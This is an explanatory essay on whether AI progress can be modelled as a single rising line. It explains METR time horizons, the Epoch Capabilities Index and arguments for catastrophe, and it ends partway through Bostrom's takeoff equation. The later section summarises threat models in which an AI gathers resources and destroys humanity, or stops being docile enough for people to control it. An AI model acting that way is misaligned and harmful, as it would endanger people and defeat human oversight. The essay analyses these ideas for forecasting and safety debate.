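# Is AI progress usefully modelled as a line rising toward human-level intelligence?

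## What it means to model AI progress as a line

The linear model of AI progress treats artificial intelligence (AI) as one quantity that rises along a regular trend, more or less by itself, to the level of human intelligence and then past it. Many charts and forecasts assume some version of it. Critics say that existential-risk pessimists and techno-optimists also share this model, although their expectations about the outcome look like opposites. The pessimists think advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing humanity or permanently disempowering it, while the optimists think AI will probably bring very large benefits.

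Critics who think the optimistic and pessimistic views of AI share a mistake do not quite agree on what it is. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic vision that both depend on a very small group of people controlling vast resources. It also rejects a one-dimensional view of intelligence, but control could be centralised without anyone modelling AI progress as a line. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) objects that utopians and dystopians alike tend to treat AI as “akin to a separate species”. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls its own view “neither utopian nor dystopian” and denies that intelligence is “a single quantity” that must be above or below a human level.

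*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), provides the closest thing to textual evidence that techno-optimists and those who warn of catastrophe both picture AI progress as a line. The paper, which builds on work by Susan Schneider, quotes a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a well-known techno-optimist, who expects specialised AI to keep becoming “less narrow” until it is as flexible as people are. It also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned of catastrophe. Bostrom imagines a machine that matches a human baseline, then matches all of humanity combined, and then far surpasses both. The two accounts are similar, but books from 2005 and 2014 cannot show that either camp needs this picture today, and each may need only part of it.

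### Basic terms

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that get their abilities from data instead of from hand-written rules. Developers first pretrain a model, which learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring is easy for verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematical proof or a program that comes with tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when someone chooses a new research direction.

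Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers know which benchmarks count. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a tight loop in which the metrics that researchers use to judge progress are also targets for further optimisation. A rising score may therefore reflect what developers chose to work on as well as any general gain in ability.

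The supposed line starts with narrow AI, which does a fixed set of tasks, sometimes far better than any person, but nothing else. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could not have navigated a city. Next comes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has several definitions. OpenAI's mission statement describes it as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”, while Google DeepMind describes it as AI “at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks”. A brilliant adviser that could not carry out a job unaided might meet DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's. Superintelligence, in Bostrom's usage, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which treats superintelligence as a stage beyond human-level AGI, warns that such a system would not be omnipotent and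 might not be able to “cure” ageing or restore the climate.

### Four claims in one picture

The linear model contains four claims:

- The one-scale claim: a single quantity of intelligence or capability usefully ranks AI systems, and people.
- The steady-trend claim: that quantity changes regularly enough over time for its past to predict its future.
- The self-driven-path claim: progress follows much the same course whatever particular developers, funders or governments choose to aim at.
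- The human-level claim: there is a recognisable point at which AI matches people in general, and passing it matters.

Someone can hold any one of these claims and deny the rest. A person who ranks every model by a single index may think that the index moves in unpredictable jumps, that a government could halt progress tomorrow, and that human scores on the index are meaningless. Another may believe that commercial and military competition will push AI along the same course whoever is in charge, but through sudden advances whose timing nobody can predict and abilities that can't be combined into a single score. Someone can also accept only the human-level claim. Testing for AGI as OpenAI defines it requires a list of jobs and a pass mark, and one can wait to see whether AI passes without assuming a general scale, a trend or an inevitable course.

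The findings of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, support the claim of a steady trend, or a family of them, more than the claim of a single scale. METR finds a regular trend in the difficulty of the software tasks that AI can complete. But its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls AI capabilities “jagged”, or uneven relative to people, and reports similar exponential trends in other domains at quite different levels. METR expects the results to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

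Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are about as pessimistic about AI as anyone in the field, don't think intelligence is a simple scalar quantity. On the If Anyone Builds It page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they add that more computing hardware may not always produce smarter AI, and that capabilities can plateau. They still consider AI dangerous, arguing that humans far outclass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is no simple scalar either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

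In a later guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that the logic of a technology alone determines its effects on society. They doubt that people will necessarily recognise AGI even after it has been built. But they also judge the development of technical capabilities to be more predictable than AI's social effects, and so accept much of the claim that progress follows a steady trend.

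These claims are not completely separate. Anyone who denies the one-scale claim but still extrapolates a trend has to say what is rising. And if one scale does hold both people and machines, AI that rises smoothly from below the human mark to above it must at some moment be level with people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where every climber who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter point, though not by the same path. But people might not notice the moment when AI draws level, and an AI with the same overall score as a person might have very different strengths and weaknesses.

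The one-scale claim also doesn't require intelligence to be a single capacity. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes intelligence realism, the view that intelligence is a single universal capacity measurable across all systems, from intelligence pluralism, the view that it is a set of diverse, context-dependent capacities that no universal measure captures. A realist will accept the one-scale claim, but one can accept it without being a realist. A decathlon score, for example, ranks athletes quite well even though it combines different physical abilities.

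### What “linear” means

In ordinary speech, a linear process advances at a constant rate. In the dispute over AI, "linear" more often means that all intelligences, human and artificial, can be ranked along a single dimension from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explicitly say that they are criticizing this ranking and that the speed of development is a separate matter.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a superior successor and human intelligence would be left far behind. People who expect this intelligence explosion don't believe that progress has a constant rate. But as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence can't explode unless there is some order from less to more intelligent.

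*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes the feedback loop in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI fits to each model's results on many benchmarks. A higher ECI yields more research labour, which yields more total research effort, which yields a higher ECI. The argument therefore depends on a single scale from the start. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the strength of each link, and Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken it.

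“Constant rate” needs some care too, because the choice of axis can turn a curve into a line. METR's time horizon is the length of task, by the time a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's original estimate was that this length doubled about every seven months. Suppose it starts at one hour:

| Months elapsed | Time horizon (hours) | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
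| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 3 |
| 28 | 16 | 4 |
| 35 | 32 | 5 |

A horizon that starts at $H_0$ reaches $H_0 \times 2^{t/7}$ after $t$ months, so it grows by a factor of $2^{12/7}$, or about 3.3, each year. On an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal numbers of hours, the plot gets steeper over time, because the first step in the table adds one hour and the last adds sixteen. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, every doubling has the same height, so the same data fall on a straight line.

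For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the growth much better than a “linear” trend, by which it means a straight line on an ordinary axis. This exponential growth looks like a straight line on the familiar chart because the chart's vertical axis is logarithmic. That axis draws the step from one hour to two the same size as the step from sixteen hours to thirty-two, but the fit cannot show whether they are equal steps in ability. A reader who sees a steady climb in intelligence has assumed that they are, probably without noticing.

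A logarithmic chart can still show acceleration, because the line bends upward if doublings come faster. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 195.8 days over the whole period for the first version of its measurements, and 165.3 days for models from 2023 on. Those figures imply growth of about 3.6-fold and 4.6-fold a year, though their uncertainty ranges overlap. An intelligence explosion would be a much sharper upward bend. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect something like this, forecasting that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They rely partly on METR's estimate that AI progress at the developer Anthropic is running at about twice its historical pace, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. The public can check only some of the grounds for that estimate, because Anthropic redacted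 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Autonomous systems and autonomous progress

"Autonomous" is similarly confusing, because it can describe either a system that acts without people or progress that happens without anyone choosing it. Siddarth and colleagues criticise developers for wanting machines independent of human input and oversight, and separately complain of "uncritically deterministic narratives about intelligence and innovation".

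Autonomy in the first sense differs from capability. ADM+S's *What is AI superintelligence?* separates the two, and notes that a system with little autonomy, one that people consult for a summary or a suggestion, brings its own risk of over-reliance. METR's measure is easy to misread as a measure of autonomy. A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, not to how long a model works unsupervised. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

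Autonomous AI systems do not make AI progress autonomous, in the sense of going the same way whatever people choose. A chess program can choose a move without help, but somebody decided to build the program. The two kinds of autonomy come closest when AI systems do AI research, because a machine would then choose the next experiment and perhaps design its own successor. People would still decide whether to supply the computers. Lifland and colleagues make their 2027 forecast “assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown”, so the forecast does not imply that progress will be the same whatever people choose.

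### What makes a model useful

A model can be useful without being true. Body mass index, a person's weight divided by the square of their height, is a crude proxy for health and is misleading for muscular people. A doctor may still do better with it than with a guess, though worse than with a blood test. Similarly, the linear model of AI progress is useful if it predicts what happens and people who rely on it make better decisions than they would with the alternatives.

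Predicting AI progress means forecasting new results, not just fitting past ones. One alternative to a single score is a profile of several. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) sets out 18 dimensions of capability and knowledge, with levels tied to the proportion of people who succeed. Eighteen numbers will nearly always fit past results more closely than one, so it is fairer to compare the two approaches on results that neither was fitted to, such as how the next AI model will do on a task that nobody has yet given it. It must also be possible to show that a forecast was wrong. The same paper notes that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people, so a prediction of human-level AI by 2030 is hard to score unless the forecaster names the tasks and the people in advance.

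Critics worry that people who rely on the line when making decisions could either waste effort or miss a warning. Evans and colleagues argue that the idea of a single ascending mind leads to policies against “a technology that may never exist”. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Schneider worries that people who expect AI to become recognisably humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard by a system that never goes through a humanlike phase. Neither argument shows that the line is useless, because policymakers without it would have to rely on some other picture, which may lead to worse decisions.

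An accurate forecast of AI technology can still be a poor guide to decisions about its social effects. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published an essay on what AI would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most of what comes next, say his predictions about the technology proved “eerily accurate”, while those about its social effects were mostly in the wrong direction. The essay would have served an engineer planning the next model well, but not a minister planning for AI's effects on elections or jobs.

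## The case for a single capability score and its trend

The best case for the linear model comes from people who measure and forecast AI, many of whom are neither existential-risk pessimists nor techno-optimists. They argue that very different AI systems can be scored on one scale, and that progress on it has been regular enough to extrapolate. Their measures can't show that progress would follow the same course regardless of what its funders wanted, and the scale doesn't have to include a point for human-level intelligence.

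### A score for every possible agent

It isn't obvious that one number could rank a chess program, a chatbot and a person, even in theory. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a definition under which it could. Roughly, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it earns rewards across a wide range of environments. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

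- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be anything that takes in observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a set of rules that determines what the agent observes after each action and what reward it gets. A game of chess is one environment and a maze is another.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1.
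- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit needed to describe an environment, so simple environments count for more. An expected reward of 0.8 in a 3-bit environment adds 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1 to an agent's score. The same reward in a 10-bit environment adds only 0.8 × 1/1,024, or about 0.0008. The score is a sum over infinitely many environments, but the weights shrink fast enough to keep it finite.

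Giving every agent a score makes any two agents comparable without using people as the unit or the standard. As with a decathlon score, two agents can reach the same total in different ways. A different weighting could reverse the ranking.

Legg and Veness (2011) argue in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that without such a definition, the people trying to build generally intelligent machines “will lack reliable techniques for measuring progress”. But no computer can calculate the score exactly. A program can only get closer and closer to it, which makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test.

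In *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers including Legg and Hutter use the score to define what AI would be progressing towards. AGI is one point on the scale. Superintelligence, which they expect to outperform large organisations of human experts at virtually everything, is much higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could run, has the highest possible score by definition. The researchers treat progress as movement along a continuum, so they see no need to say exactly where AGI or superintelligence begins, as long as a large gap separates them.

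They also say that their use of the score is “not literal”. It is the limit they would approach by testing AI on wider and wider classes of tasks, and nobody has scored a real system on it. With ideal algorithms, the score would rise smoothly as computing power grew, but they accept that real systems may have jagged abilities and improve unevenly. They say that measuring general intelligence beyond the human level with any finite benchmark is an unsolved problem. The theory therefore shows that a single scale is coherent, but leaves open whether anyone can measure real systems on it. To extrapolate from real AI systems, the researchers recommend a much less ambitious method that combines benchmark scores.

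### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can only distinguish between models within a narrow range of ability. Epoch AI points out that a bad model and a terrible one will both score 0%, while a good model and a superb one will both score 100%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combine many benchmarks of different difficulty into a single scale that covers a wider range. Epoch AI uses their method, with regularly updated data, to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

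Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairings. With so many scores missing, a simple average would be unfair, because a strong model tested only on hard benchmarks could rank below a weak model tested only on easy ones. Both Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI include only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

To deal with the gaps, they adapted the item response model, which psychologists use to infer test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of scores. Each AI model gets one number for its ability, $\theta$. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, $b$, and a slope, $a$, which controls how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

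$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1. A model whose ability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a model two units above should score 1/(1 + 0.135), or 88%.

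| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score if slope is 1 | Expected score if slope is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

Equal steps in ability raise the score a lot in the middle of the curve and only a little near the ends. A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well, but it soon becomes useless as models improve.

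Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A was tested only on an easy benchmark, where it scored 73%, and model B only on a hard one, where it scored 27%. A third model, C, scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, C's capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and equal to the hard one's. A's capability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty, so it is one unit below C's. B's capability is one unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, so it is also one unit below C's. A and B are therefore equally capable, even though their scores were 46 percentage points apart.

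The real calculation does this for all the models and benchmarks at once. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. The calculation doesn't use a model's release date or how much computing power went into it, so nothing in the method forces newer models to score higher.

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. So would doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the slopes. The scale's zero point and unit are therefore arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that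 GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The scale also has no maximum. Epoch AI refits everything when new results come in, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* converts an ECI back into something more concrete by plotting the scores that a model with that ECI should get on three mathematics benchmarks, alongside the actual results. GPT-4, with an ECI of about 126, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of harder competition problems. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still.

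Ho and colleagues don't believe one number fully captures what a model can do. They chose the simplest version of the method to see whether it would be informative, and found that its rankings broadly matched people's experience of using the models. Highly specialised models can get a low ECI despite being excellent in their own field. The method also treats a whole benchmark as a single test item, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

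Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had publicly reported a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models seemed only 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This offers some reassurance, but developers can work on a skill without reporting a score for it, so the comparison could miss much of this training.

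### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to picture than an ECI because it is measured in human working time. The original measurements, in Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second. A typical three-second task was to pick the shell script out of four files. A nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.

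METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to unusually slow ones than an ordinary average. If one person took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean would be two hours and the ordinary average two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable times for them.

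AI agents attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is a model plus software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. For each agent, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with $\log h$ as ability and $\log t$ as difficulty. But METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people on it, whereas the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how AI models perform on it.

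When a task's length equals the agent's time horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is 50%. If, for simplicity, $\beta$ is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, each doubling of a task's length adds one unit of difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon should then succeed on 88% of half-hour tasks, 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks, and its success rate should be 80% on tasks of about 46 minutes. Real agents' success rates fell more gradually as tasks got longer, so their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

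A 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can evidently differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI.

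### What eight hours does and doesn't mean

METR gives three reasons not to conclude that an AI with an eight-hour time horizon could automate all jobs.

METR timed people who were new to each problem, as a new hire or freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the project can be much faster. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on real issues in METR's own software. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about 27 to 96 minutes.

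The tasks also come mainly from a few technical fields. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original paper's main authors, reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with an eight-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of about five to twelve minutes in visual computer use.

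METR's tasks are verifiable and come with clear instructions, whereas most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can check. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the quality of the whole result instead of running automatic tests. A 50% success rate is also too low for some tasks, which are worth delegating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that people can delegate.

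The horizon estimates are less exact than they look. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. As models succeed at nearly all the available tasks, the estimates depend more on how analysts process the data. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those for older models. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

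Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make and to time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* expects the difficulty to grow exponentially and the results to become less meaningful, because few jobs that long are self-contained. Time horizons have outlasted ordinary benchmarks, as intended, but they still depend on a supply of tasks that AI can't yet do.

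### Why forecasters use a common scale

Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A forecaster who follows a single benchmark then has no trend left to extrapolate, even though AI may still be improving just as fast. A common scale across benchmarks can continue as long as someone keeps adding harder tests that overlap with the old ones.

A combined score also seems to carry more information than most of the individual benchmarks in it. Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability score could predict METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median accounted for 62%. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but with only about ten models, a close fit could easily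 arise by luck. The 38 benchmarks in the score did not include METR's tasks, so the score was not predicting one of its own inputs, though several of those benchmarks, like METR's tasks, test programming.

For forecasting, the slope of the trend matters more than any single measurement. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this by supposing their time horizons are wrong by a factor of ten. Tenfold growth takes about 3.3 doublings, so at one doubling every seven months, the error would move a predicted date by about 23 months. That error is serious for someone planning next year's budget but small for someone asking whether AI will do month-long software projects this decade or in the second half of the century.

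The forecast is much more sensitive to the shape of the trend. *Time horizon limitations* gives an example from the AI Futures timelines model, in which one parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing that parameter can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

Even so, extrapolating the trend is a better default than predicting an imminent breakthrough or stall. Such predictions are hard to refute because the event can always be a year away, while extrapolation gives a number and a date that anybody can check. From their data up to late 2025, Ho and colleagues projected a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive because it doesn't account for what has been driving the trend. Someone who expects a different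 result has to say what will change. Ho and colleagues suggest that slower growth in computing power would flatten the line, and that AI that speeds up AI research would steepen it.

A trend also makes unexpected changes in the pace of progress easier to see. In simulations where the pace suddenly doubled, the method of Ho and colleagues usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed, so an alarm would justify investigating, but not yet announcing an intelligence explosion.

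### The objection that capability has no unit

Some critics accept that these measures can rank models but deny that they show how far apart the models are. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that claims about the speed of AI progress need an interval scale, on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. Celsius is such a scale for temperature, but Lewis says AI capability has none, so a small gain on a benchmark may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly criticises people who plot benchmark scores and then do arithmetic on them to look for speed-ups.

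Epoch AI says that a rise on the ECI from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but the equal steps come from the logistic curve that the researchers chose. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right. On their scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is nearly twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 hid the size of the improvement, or that there is too little data on older models. Lewis thinks the step sizes are simply products of the method.

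Time horizons are measured in hours, which are a real unit, but of time rather than ability. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then correspond to four doublings, or a 16-fold increase, so the same progress looks linear on the ECI and exponential in time horizons. Hardly anyone believes that AI has improved more in the past seven months than in all of its previous history, but as Lewis notes, that would follow if hours were the true unit of capability and the horizon doubled every six months.

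The defenders' best reply is to concede the point about units and show what the scores can still be used for. One commenter told Lewis that “basically everyone who works on the metrics” agrees with that point. Ho and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, but say that many uses of the scores don't require an intuitive reading of them, such as estimating how much less computing power a new model needs to match an old one. In principle, this requires only a way to tell when two models are equally capable, but their main estimate, about six times less each year, also assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Their more direct comparisons of similar models avoid that assumption, but the results range from 2 to 400 times less.

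Relabelling the axis changes the shape of the curve, but not the date when AI systems are forecast to reach a given model's level or pass a given test. If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, for example, a forecast that the ECI will rise by ten points is also a forecast that the horizon will quadruple over the same period. The steady-trend claim needs progress to be regular on some axis that forecasters can identify in advance, whether or not that axis shows the true size of each step.

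Even some claims about acceleration remain true when the score axis is smoothly stretched or squeezed. If progress suddenly doubles in speed, rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the doubling by the same factor, so the second is still twice the first. Gradual acceleration is different, because a change of axis, such as a switch to a logarithmic one, can create or remove it.

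Lewis's stronger objection to claims of sudden changes is that the tests may have changed along with the models. Both the ECI and time horizons appear to speed up in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Benchmarks introduced at about the same time concentrated on reasoning and tend to have steeper slopes than older ones. Part of the apparent speed-up could therefore come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, though Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. Ho and colleagues found that the overall rate of progress barely changed when they repeatedly dropped a random selection of benchmarks, but dropping benchmarks at random wouldn't remove a bias that most of the new ones share.

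Lewis would rather judge AI by specific outcomes, and thinks economic figures are the least bad summary. A doubling of unemployment is easy to understand, but nobody knows quite what an ECI of 300 would mean. Lewis acknowledges, however, that economic figures lag behind the technology and may give little warning. A government that wants to prepare before unemployment doubles needs a measure that changes earlier, even if its units are partly a matter of convention.

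## What arguments for AI catastrophe need from the line

A capability trend, however regular, doesn't imply catastrophe. Arguments for catastrophe add claims about what powerful AI systems would do, and the best-known version depends heavily on those claims. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sets out four theses. The intelligence explosion thesis holds that an AI that improves itself could become vastly more capable in what people would consider a short time. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, including making as many paper clips as possible. The complexity of value thesis holds that human values are too intricate to capture in a simple instruction such as "make people happy". The instrumental convergence thesis holds that AIs with very different goals would nearly all have reason to acquire energy, materials and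 computing power, so an AI could destroy humanity even if none of its goals concerned humans.

Of the theses used to argue for AI catastrophe, only the intelligence explosion thesis is about how AI progresses. The others would be no less plausible if advanced AI appeared suddenly after a century without progress. Pessimists therefore need the line, if at all, to show that AI will become powerful enough for its goals to matter, and perhaps that this will happen soon or too fast for people to react.

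### Good's explosion and Yudkowsky's scale

The original version of the explosion thesis is Good's argument about machines that design ever better machines. His first machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but the argument relies only on its ability to design machines. A machine that was superb at design but bad at poetry would still set off the explosion. The argument therefore requires a scale of design ability with the human level marked on it, because the machine has to design better than the people who built it, but it doesn't require a trend. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He was wrong about the date, but his reasoning doesn't depend on it.

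The idea of an intelligence explosion wasn't originally an argument for catastrophe. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) ties human survival to building the machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later pessimists accepted the idea of an explosion but doubted that the machine would be so docile.

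Yudkowsky added a picture of the line in *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences. In everyday life, he writes, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. His longer scale starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost on top of each other, and then continues far to the right. Both men have the same brain parts, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which was which. If that is the right scale, an AI that took decades to climb from mouse to chimpanzee might pass through the whole human range before anyone had drawn the right conclusion from its progress. Human level is a rather unimportant mark on this line, since nothing about it would make a machine slow down there.

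The distance between the two men depends on what the axis measures. Yudkowsky means differences in brain design. When he showed the picture at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right, which is also reasonable if the axis measures contributions to physics. Chess programs took many years to get from the level of a decent amateur to that of the world champion, although amateurs and champions have much the same brain. The picture is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI will progress, but it does undermine the assumption that AI will linger at the human level just because people are there.

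Yudkowsky's 2013 paper relies much less on a single scale. He defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, but adds that the label hardly matters for anything powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star. His argument depends on the return on reinvesting cognitive work in better cognition, which he introduces by analogy with a nuclear pile. If each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones, the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially when it is above 1. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. For AI, a low return would mean that self-improvement dies out, a return slightly above 1 would mean that the world economy gradually speeds up, and a much higher return would mean an explosion.

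Yudkowsky concedes that these cases are points on a spectrum that reduces several independent dimensions to one. He also lists the date of an intelligence explosion among the things people probably can't know, which suggests that he isn't relying on a steady trend.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* comes closest to drawing the line and then doing sums with it. Its fourth chapter asks how long the step from human-level AI to something radically smarter would take. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, lists his three possibilities: a slow takeoff over decades or centuries, a moderate one over months or years, and a fast one over minutes to days. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff likely. He models the speed as

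$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

- $I$ is the system's intelligence, and $dI/dt$ is how fast it rises.
- $O$ is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system.
- $R$ is recalcitrance, the effort needed for each extra unit of intelligence.

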